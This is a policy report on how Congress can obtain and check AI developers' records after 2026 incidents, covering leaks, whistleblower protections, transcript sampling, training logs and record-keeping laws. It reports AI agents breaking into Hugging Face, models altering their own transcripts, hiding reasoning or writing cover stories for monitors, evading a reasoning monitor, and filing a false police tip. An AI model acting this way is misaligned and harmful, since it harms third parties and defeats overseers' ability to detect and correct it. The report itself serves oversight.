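A congressional committee could get the same documents much more easily from the company. It could subpoena OpenAI for everything the company has produced, or later produces, to California, the FTC or any private plaintiff over the break-in. OpenAI's lawyers would already have found, reviewed and numbered the documents, so they could hardly argue that producing another copy was a burden. A protective order normally restricts what a party does with its opponent's documents, so it would not stop OpenAI from sharing its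 own. The committee would still need to write separate requests for training logs and any other records nobody else had demanded.

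## Leaks and whistleblowers

A committee can request a record by name only if it knows the record exists, and it often learns this from an employee or a reporter. There is no official count of how inquiries begin, but employees and leaked documents prompted the best-known congressional inquiries into how Meta treats children and how OpenAI treats its staff. The public first learned of the Hugging Face break-in from Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

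### What earlier leaks produced

In August 2021, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Facebook for its research on how its products affected young people's mental health. Facebook sent a six-page reply without the studies. The next month, the Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on those studies. Its source was Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had copied tens of thousands of pages before she left the company. On one slide, Facebook's researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

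Haugen's lawyers gave the documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, and gave redacted copies to Congress. A Senate subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal then heard from a Facebook executive on September 30, Haugen on October 5 and the head of Instagram in December. The senators received much more than they had asked for in August, but nearly all of it came from Haugen. Facebook published two sets of slides, with notes disputing how the press had interpreted them.

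The OpenAI disclosures of 2024 produced less. In June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind called for better protection for staff who warn about AI risks. Their open letter gave few details, and Platformer headlined its article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signers blamed their confidentiality agreements for the omissions. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that such agreements illegally stopped staff from talking to regulators.

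Senator Chuck Grassley got a copy of the whistleblowers' letter, and his staff asked OpenAI for records twice that month. On August 1 he wrote to Sam Altman, according to a copy of his letter kept by Longterm Wiki. He asked for the company's updated agreements and for records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. Grassley was in the minority and could not compel an answer. Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published any records from the company. OpenAI did say it had dropped its non-disparagement terms. Grassley also cited reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o. A spokesperson denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been "stressful for our teams", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).

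Senator Josh Hawley had more success with Meta a year later. On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages that had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages, which it called errors. Hawley opened an inquiry the next day as chairman of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and asked for every draft and final version of the rulebook by September 19. His office told Business Insider that Meta missed the deadline, citing a technical problem, and then delivered a first batch of documents. It probably helped that Hawley was a chairman and that Meta had already admitted the rulebook existed.

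On September 9, 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to another Senate Judiciary subcommittee about children's safety in virtual reality. They belonged to a group of current and former employees who had given Congress internal documents. The group alleged that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block sensitive research. Sattizahn said his manager ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Meta called the allegations a false narrative built on a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 relevant studies since 2022.

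The senators obtained sworn testimony and the employees' documents. But if Sattizahn is right, Meta responded to one leak by keeping fewer records, and Congress cannot use a subpoena to obtain interview records that the company has deleted.

### The 2026 disclosures

Staff remarks and press reports shaped many of the questions that members sent OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Blumenthal, for example, asked why the company had not disclosed that its agents had used the German website. Outside researchers thought the company had discovered this use by June.

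An October 29 letter from Rep. Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats best shows what a leak can add. The New York Times had reported that two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Casar had asked in August about earlier warnings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the members complained that OpenAI's August 31 reply did not mention these two. Without the press report, Casar would have had no way of knowing about them.

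The members asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13, and no reply appears to be public. They also asked why OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI had been looking for the source of a September article about the design of its new model, Astra. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages in some of their chats with an outside safety researcher.

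OpenAI said it had fired the three researchers for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it (ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026)). The three deny leaking to the press or sharing confidential information outside the company. They also say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI has not published its findings, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

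Korbak, Wang and Balesni would all make good witnesses. They write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation and that Balesni also worked on it. Korbak may therefore be able to say whether OpenAI refused any of METR's requests for information, a question Blumenthal put to the company in September. No committee appears to have called any of the three.

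The broadest disclosure came on November 24, when Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

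Casar said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Senator Brian Schatz said waiting until next year was indefensible. But public hearings would identify people who had asked a reporter not to name them, so a committee would do better to start with private interviews.

### Can an employee safely give documents to Congress?

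An OpenAI engineer might want to give a committee transcripts in which a model hides its reasoning from monitors. The engineer may have seen something dangerous but nothing illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, so they have done little for employees who feared risks that were still legal.

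A federal employee would be safer. Section 7211 of title 5 of the US Code forbids interference with federal employees' right to give information to Congress, a committee or a single member. A tester at CAISI could use it to give Casar an unclassified report now, before Democrats take over any committee. But section 7211 provides no remedy for employees who lose their jobs. They would have to rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The tester should also get legal advice before handing over a developer's trade secrets. Classified results must go through authorised channels, such as an inspector general.

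Section 4712 of title 41 gives similar protection to employees of most federal contractors, including when they report such a danger to a member or committee of Congress. OpenAI has had federal contracts, so its engineer might qualify. But the transcripts may have nothing to do with government work, and a judge might require a closer connection to a contract. Nobody seems to have tested this in a case about AI safety.

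Securities law protects a narrower group of disclosures. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency, but it does not cover reports to Congress. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected shareholder fraud and certain related offences to a member or committee of Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company sold shares to the public in November, an offering described in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If Anthropic told investors that a safeguard worked while its own tests showed it failing, an employee could probably take the test results to Congress under the Act, but the Act would be little help if the company had described the danger accurately.

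The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A committee investigator probably counts as an official, but the Act does not mention Congress. It also does not stop a company from firing that person, and it may not prevent a lawsuit over a broken confidentiality agreement.

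California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, comes closest to the engineer's situation. Since January 2026 it has barred developers of these models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Such a risk means, roughly, that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The protection has two important limits:

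- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the transcripts while doing other work would probably fall outside it.
- It protects reports to California's attorney general, "a federal authority" and some people inside the company. The law does not define a federal authority, so a court might have to decide whether Congress is one.

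SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. A committee could request the reports, with identifying details removed, and the companies' responses.

Even an employee with a good legal defence may not want to test it. Sayidali and colleagues write that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, testified to Hawley's subcommittee in April 2025, after Meta had won an arbitration order restricting what she could say in promoting her memoir. Hawley said the company was threatening her with $50,000 in damages for each disparaging statement.

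A committee chair can reduce the risk to a willing witness by issuing a subpoena, so the witness can tell an employer or a court that they had to comply. The subpoena should name the documents as well as require testimony. The Speech or Debate Clause protects members who use a leaked document in their legislative work, but not the employee who copied it.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill many of these gaps. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies, including those who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. It would also cover disclosures to Congress, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill might not protect evaluators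 hired to test models or employees who report violations of state AI laws.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not become law before January 3, it will expire with the current Congress and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

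### What a leak can prove

A genuine internal document can show what someone at the company knew and when. If OpenAI's employees put their warnings about monitoring in writing, for instance, a dated copy would show that the company had been warned before the break-in. It would not show whether most of their colleagues agreed or whether anyone later fixed the problem.

Leakers also choose what to copy, and a striking sentence may mislead without the rest of the file. Facebook said the "one in three" on Haugen's slide referred only to girls who already had body image issues. It added that on 11 other subjects, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Facebook had an interest in making this argument, but it was right about the one-in-three figure, so a senator who quoted the slide as a finding about all teenage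 girls would have been wrong.

Anonymous accounts prove less than documents. Mills's two dozen sources are good evidence that many people close to Anthropic and OpenAI are frightened, but a congressional committee needs the evaluation records to learn how often the unreleased models hide their reasoning, under what conditions, and whether the same few tests alarmed everyone.

### Turning a leak into evidence

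Suppose an employee gives committee staff a two-page memo warning that OpenAI had switched off monitoring for some tests. The staff could take these steps:

1. **Protect the source and the records.** Staff keep one untouched copy, note how and when they received it, and limit who can see it. The chair then asks OpenAI to preserve all records about monitoring its tests, a request broad enough not to reveal the memo.
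2. **Authenticate the memo.** Staff check its names, dates and project titles against known documents, and ask a second employee to describe it without seeing it. They can then ask OpenAI whether it is genuine, if the source agrees that this is safe. They should not send OpenAI the copy, because companies can put hidden marks or small differences in wording in each employee's version.
3. **Work out what else must exist.** The memo probably had recipients, replies and earlier drafts. If someone switched off monitoring, the system's settings should show when, and a manager may have approved it.
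4. **Request those records by name.** Hawley did this when he asked Meta for every draft of its rulebook. If only a few people saw the memo, the committee can protect its source by requesting all monitoring memos from the same six months.
5. **Take sworn testimony.** Staff question the memo's author first, then the people who received it, and finally the executive who made the decision. They should interview several employees at the author's level, so that the witness list does not point to the source. They should also ask each witness what the memo leaves out.

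Press reports can help with the third and fourth steps even when no document has leaked. The table lists suggested record requests based on the autumn's reports. The last two rows are based instead on the companies' own statements, which can also reveal that a record exists.

| What became public | Records to request |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI employee told *Time* that related incidents had been happening for some time | The company's internal list of incidents, with dates and severity ratings |
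| Two OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring | Any written warnings, the executives' replies and the testing schedule |
| Unreleased models hid their reasoning, according to Mills's sources | Transcripts and scores from tests of whether models' written reasoning matches their actions |
| OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements | The requirements, the date of adoption and a list of releases they have delayed |
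| Anthropic said it had delayed training a new model by at least six weeks | The decision memo and the list of problems that staff must fix before training starts |

### The companies' objections

AI companies have good reasons to investigate leaks. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of revealing how its models work internally, which competitors and foreign governments would want to know. Free Press Journal reports that police had recently arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms. Anthropic cites the risk of leaks as its reason for not sharing model designs with METR. An employee who copies a folder of transcripts may also unknowingly expose victims' passwords or a working attack.

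Companies also need employees to trust one another. OpenAI said after the firings that its staff "cannot do the work in front of us without a high degree of trust". Engineers may be less willing to write down a half-formed worry if they think a colleague will send it to a reporter. The researchers made almost the same argument against OpenAI, saying the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak.

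These objections are strongest for model designs and working exploits, which a committee seldom needs from a leaker. They are much weaker for a memo warning executives about poor monitoring, which contains little that a competitor could use. A committee can tell potential sources what it does not want and give them a secure way to send the rest. It could also ask to privately read OpenAI's file on its investigation of the three researchers. If the file shows that they gave away model designs, OpenAI's decision would look much more reasonable. If it mostly contains conversations about safety, other employees will have good reason to worry about talking to Congress.

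## Checking whether the records are complete and what they show

If a company gives a committee 1,300 transcripts and leaves out another 1,300, staff will not notice the omission by reading the ones they have. They need a second record to compare with the transcripts, and people who know how to compare them.

METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much work it takes to check records. The investigators had more expertise and more cooperation from the company than most committees can expect, but they still think their analysis contains errors they haven't caught.

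### What three investigators did in six days

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

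The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report and limited them to 30 word-for-word extracts from the models' reasoning, although their private version had more than 100. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

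No one person could have read all of the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a typical transcript had two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read it and about 65 working years to read the whole set.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced more than 1,000 pages of analysis, but some of it was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, and often accepted the reasoning of the agents they were studying. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*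 quotes Hjalmar Wijk of METR calling the analysis "very credulous". The models under study had also altered some of the transcripts, and an early automated search for deception missed the changes.

A committee should copy the investigators' test for missing records. After their first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for where an agent wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, and the results suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

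There is no sign that OpenAI hid the rest. It had assembled the first set by searching for signs of the intrusion, which missed most of what happened. For the third visit, it used a simpler method, searching the two models' transcripts from that week's evaluation for the message board's address. This produced about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. When the investigators repeated their test on the full collection, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely source of six more.

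This history partly answers Blumenthal's question about whether OpenAI restricted the reviewers' access. On August 3 the investigators proposed a broader set of data but said they could go ahead without it if their report explained the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying the data would take too long to collect. Nine days later, after the test had exposed the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back to see a fuller set.

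Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". Casar said it gave "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access", which is harsh but accurate on the main facts. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the period after the Hugging Face attack, when agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. The investigators were not allowed to study that period. The investigation also fell short of METR's own standard for thoroughness, which includes running the models involved and searching their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

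OpenAI still deserves credit for letting outsiders in while its own investigation was under way. A company spokesperson said it would use what it learned to support future independent investigations. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they admit that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting them in affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A committee does not depend on being invited back, so it should choose its own dates and questions.

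### Why a random sample is not enough

Tracing 100 messages worked because there were tens of thousands to choose from. Rare events are much harder to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins among 141,006 runs. Suppose each happened in a single run, and a committee read 1,300 runs chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one of the three would be

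1 − (1 − 1,300/141,006)³ ≈ 2.7%.

For a 95% chance, the committee would need to read about 89,000 runs, or 63% of the total.

The real odds were slightly better, because one of the incidents involved four runs, making six runs in all. A sample of 1,300 would include at least one of the six about 5.4% of the time, and a committee would have to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding one. But a committee would want to find all three incidents, and a 95% chance of that would require reading about 137,000 runs, nearly all of them.

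Reading all 141,006 records would not have revealed a fourth break-in. Anthropic said in a September 9 report that its July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR. The transcripts included a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, three months before the earliest incident Anthropic had announced. A week before the report, Casar had asked the company whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

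Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

A month later the company disclosed more incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models running commands on a server through a software flaw, getting around restrictions on data, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to government agencies. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic had widened its review beyond cybersecurity tests and said it would report further cases as the review continued.

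Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than the break-ins, so they do not contradict its September result. But they show that a count depends heavily on what a company searches for. A search for break-ins could easily miss a false tip to the police, which was one of the October cases. A company that searches carefully will also report more incidents than one that hardly looks, so a committee should not treat a low count as proof of safety.

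A committee should ask how the company searched as well as what it found. The company should list the collections it searched and those it left out, the search terms or AI instructions it used, and the number of transcripts that passed each stage. Staff can then test whether the search finds known incidents. Anthropic's September search found the four known break-ins again, which is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence that the search would find incidents of a different kind.

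Alert logs provide another check, because a monitoring system may have flagged a run that a later search missed. But these logs have gaps too. Anthropic found in testing that its new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the break-in by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Random samples can still catch problems that searches and alerts miss. If staff read 300 random transcripts that the search had not flagged and found no problems, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts had a problem. But Anthropic's September search left about 472 million transcripts unflagged, and 1% of those is 4.7 million, so a clean sample would not rule out a rare and dangerous problem.

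### Evaluation records: settings and versions

Staff should first establish exactly which model the company tested. The record should include the version's internal identifier, because one product name can cover several versions. The January break-in involved an early version of Opus 4.6, not the one customers used. The record should also list the safeguards that were on. In Anthropic's July incidents, the models had their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that the company normally adds to public versions.

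Committee staff need to check the described test settings against what the test computers could do. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the computers were connected to the internet. A committee that received only the written test plan would have read that the test had no internet access. It could have found the connection in the contractor's network logs, if those logs were kept.

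OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave its models. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test involved, comes with standard prompt templates that companies can use unchanged or adapt. Staff could compare OpenAI's prompt with the template and ask about every difference.

Next, staff should compare the number of runs the company started with the number of transcripts it delivered. The company should explain any shortfall and mark incomplete transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that most of their transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the computers running the agents sometimes reset. A committee can't assume that every gap has a technical cause.

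Hugging Face's records would allow a better test than the message board did, because OpenAI does not control them. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face's investigators identified about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Staff could choose 100 of these at random and ask OpenAI to find each one in the transcripts. If OpenAI could find only 60, the committee would have strong evidence, before reading any transcript in full, that records were missing.

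### Training logs: gaps and alerts

A training log is easier to check for gaps. Training software usually numbers its steps and records measurements at regular intervals, so a log that jumps from step 12,000 to step 14,000 has a visible gap. The cause may be innocent, such as a crash followed by a restart from a saved copy of the model. Staff can compare the company's explanation with the dates of the saved copies and the history of changes to the training code.

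They should also match the log against the monitoring system's own list of alerts. For each alert, they need to know what the model was doing, who saw the warning and whether anyone changed the training afterwards. OpenAI wrote in its August report that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training", according to Forlini. To find out when the increase began, a committee should request the log from the start of May or earlier, before the first known message, rather than from June 26, when the METR and Redwood review began.

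Changes to scoring are especially important. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may learn to take them without saying so. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. Staff should ask every developer whether training has ever rewarded or penalised its models' written reasoning, even by accident, and compare the reasoning with the actions in each transcript.

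### Incident files: alerts and notices

For an incident file, staff need to know at least when the model acted, when the first alert went off, when someone understood it, and when the company told the people affected. A company's public timeline may give only some of these times. The table sets out what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed.

| Incident | Models acted | Company understood | People affected learned | Public announcement |
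|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Peak of attack July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face announced it on July 16 | July 21, by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | July 24 | Notices sent July 27; one organisation still not reached by July 30 | July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August or early September | By September 9 | September 9 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | By October 9 | October 9 |

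The date when a company says it understood an incident is the easiest to dispute. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it found evidence that its own models were responsible. Forlini quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A committee should ask for the July 17 message and every earlier alert, with the automatic record of who opened each alert and when. These records could show whether anyone already suspected OpenAI's own models by July 17, which would change how the message should be read.

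In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to discover that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the police a false tip about a homicide. The police had already marked the tip as spam. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The available accounts do not give the date Anthropic first told the city, so a committee would need the notice itself to determine whether Anthropic waited after discovering the tip, and for how long.

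Notices should be easier to find from now on. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Trump administration officials said on October 9 they were requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. Anthropic has not named most of the organisations in its October disclosure, partly at their request. It could give a committee the names confidentially, so staff could compare the notices with the organisations' own logs.

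### What a transcript can prove

A complete transcript can still mislead its readers. In September Anthropic revised its July explanation that its models had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said.

Anthropic changed its view after running experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. Casar had suspected something similar, and the results support that suspicion more than they support Anthropic's original explanation.

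The experiments also weakened a reassuring finding that Anthropic had stressed in July, that the newest of its models involved in the incidents stopped attacking once it identified the target as real. When researchers reran that model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic now says that stopping may have been "a lucky outcome". The original transcript was accurate, but it recorded only one of the model's possible responses.

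A committee should therefore request the results of any reruns along with the transcripts. It needs every result, the number of attempts and the changes researchers made for each attempt, since a company could otherwise report only its most favourable experiments. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outside researchers can check its interpretation of that incident, but they can't repeat the experiments without access to the same model. METR's review, initially set at eight weeks, could provide an independent check.

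### Certifications and criminal penalties

When a company finishes handing over documents, House committees commonly ask it or its lawyer to certify in writing that it searched diligently and produced everything relevant. The certificate is often unsworn and gives little detail about the search. A committee investigating AI should ask for a sworn certificate that describes where the company looked, what it left out and what it has deleted. The engineer who ran the search should sign it too, because a lawyer can honestly certify something without knowing that a colleague got it wrong.

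Anthropic's experience shows why a sworn description of the search matters. If the company had sworn in early August that it knew of only three break-ins, the statement would have been true, but the committee would still have been misinformed. Anthropic would not have committed a crime by making an honest mistake. A sworn description of the search would have given staff a chance to spot the missing transcripts.

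Several federal laws punish lying to Congress or keeping records from it. A false statement in an investigation authorised by a committee or subcommittee can bring up to five years in prison, even if it is unsworn, but prosecutors must prove that it mattered and that the person knew it was false. Perjury carries the same maximum sentence, as does corruptly obstructing a congressional inquiry, which can include withholding or concealing documents. Destroying or altering a record to keep it out of an official proceeding, including one before Congress, can bring up to 20 years. An organisation convicted of a felony can usually be fined up to $500,000 for each offence, and sometimes much more.

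The Justice Department prosecuted BP over its reply to an ordinary letter. In May 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Ed Markey, then chairman of a House subcommittee, wrote to BP to ask how much oil was leaking into the Gulf of Mexico. In 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress. It admitted that an executive acting on its behalf had withheld documents and given false and misleading information about the flow. A judge dismissed the obstruction charge against the executive in 2015, and a jury acquitted him of lying to federal agents.

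Falsely denying that records exist can also be a crime. In 2019 a jury convicted Roger Stone, an adviser to Donald Trump, of obstructing a House investigation and lying to it, including about whether he had relevant emails and texts. Trump later pardoned him. As with criminal contempt, a committee needs the Justice Department to bring a case, and a president can pardon anyone convicted. The risk of prosecution is still likely to worry an engineer or lawyer who has to sign a certificate personally.

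To prove that a company lied, investigators also need to know what records it had. Staff should keep every version of the records the company produces and note when each arrived, so they can compare files if the company later replaces one. Digital fingerprints help staff detect changes, but they can't show that the original file was complete or accurate.

### Who can do this work for Congress

In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and technology. Since 2019, the Government Accountability Office has had a science and technology assessment team that can help committees understand a technical subject or review an agency's work. The Congressional Research Service has policy analysts, and a fellowship programme called TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, usually for about a year. None of these is a standing team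 for examining thousands of AI transcripts.

A committee can fill part of the gap by hiring temporary consultants, with approval from the House or Senate committee that oversees such contracts. For a case like OpenAI's, the investigating committee would want someone who has run AI evaluations, a digital forensics specialist and a statistician to work with its investigative lawyers. It should also ask about their ties to developers. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies. Many of the best candidates will have similar ties, so a committee that excluded everyone with them might have few people left to hire.

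Computing power could be as hard to get as people. A committee should not accept $400,000 in computing credits from a company it is investigating, and it should avoid relying on that company's models to analyse their own conduct. Using models from two other developers would help, because staff could look closely at where their answers differed.

Sensitive transcripts may have to stay in a secure room without a network connection. Staff could run an open-weight model on a computer there, but it would be slow. For comparison, the METR and Redwood team could process up to 400 million tokens a minute on OpenAI's systems by its third visit. With one computer, a committee would have to narrow the files with keyword searches before using AI on the rest. Alternatively, the company could provide the computing power. Staff could then check the results by adding a few transcripts with known problems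 and seeing whether the system found them.

The METR and Redwood investigators took four weeks from agreeing on their questions to publishing their report, and they covered only a small part of the incident. A committee that also examined training would need longer. Even one expert could help a lot at the start by asking for run counts, search methods and alert logs before the company decides what to send. That would be a good first task for the AI security adviser Senator Hassan is trying to hire.

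## Writing record-keeping and access into law

Congress can subpoena only records that exist. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and investigators asked Boeing for the records of who had removed and refitted it at the factory. In March the company told Senator Maria Cantwell that it had searched extensively and found none. Its working theory was that staff had never created them, although Boeing's procedures required it. The factory's security system had overwritten its video of the work. The aircraft's voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, so it had also overwritten the sound of the accident.

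A better subpoena would not have recovered any of this. In May 2024, Congress passed a law that addressed part of the problem by requiring new airliners to carry recorders that keep 25 hours of sound.

US law imposes few record-keeping or disclosure duties on AI developers. A developer can generally delete transcripts and network logs when it likes unless it expects an investigation or a lawsuit, and a preservation request protects only what is left when it arrives. A statute can impose duties before anything goes wrong. In Anthropic's April break-in, a duty to create records would have required the company to log all traffic leaving the test environment, and a duty to retain them would have preserved those logs until it started looking in July. A duty to report would have required it to notify a government office within days of the discovery. A duty to open records would have let an outside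 inspector read the transcripts without Anthropic's permission. The American laws passed so far deal mostly with reporting.

### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

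A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use, but doesn't have to include a transcript.

SB 53 has only one retention duty. A developer that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must keep the redacted text for five years. The developer can still delete the test records summarized in that document.

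New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is very similar. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. That period can start when a developer learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't delay the report by continuing to investigate. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, and could ask for more detailed accounts of incidents.

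Earlier versions of New York's law required much more. An earlier State Senate text required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol with the date of every revision. The version the governor first signed, in December 2025, also required them to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Those records are close to what a congressional committee would want. But the governor had negotiated a replacement with lawmakers, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement omitted the duty to keep these testing records.

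California made similar cuts. One California State Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. Another California Legislature analysis shows that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois has since gone further than either state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Illinois law, signed in July, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

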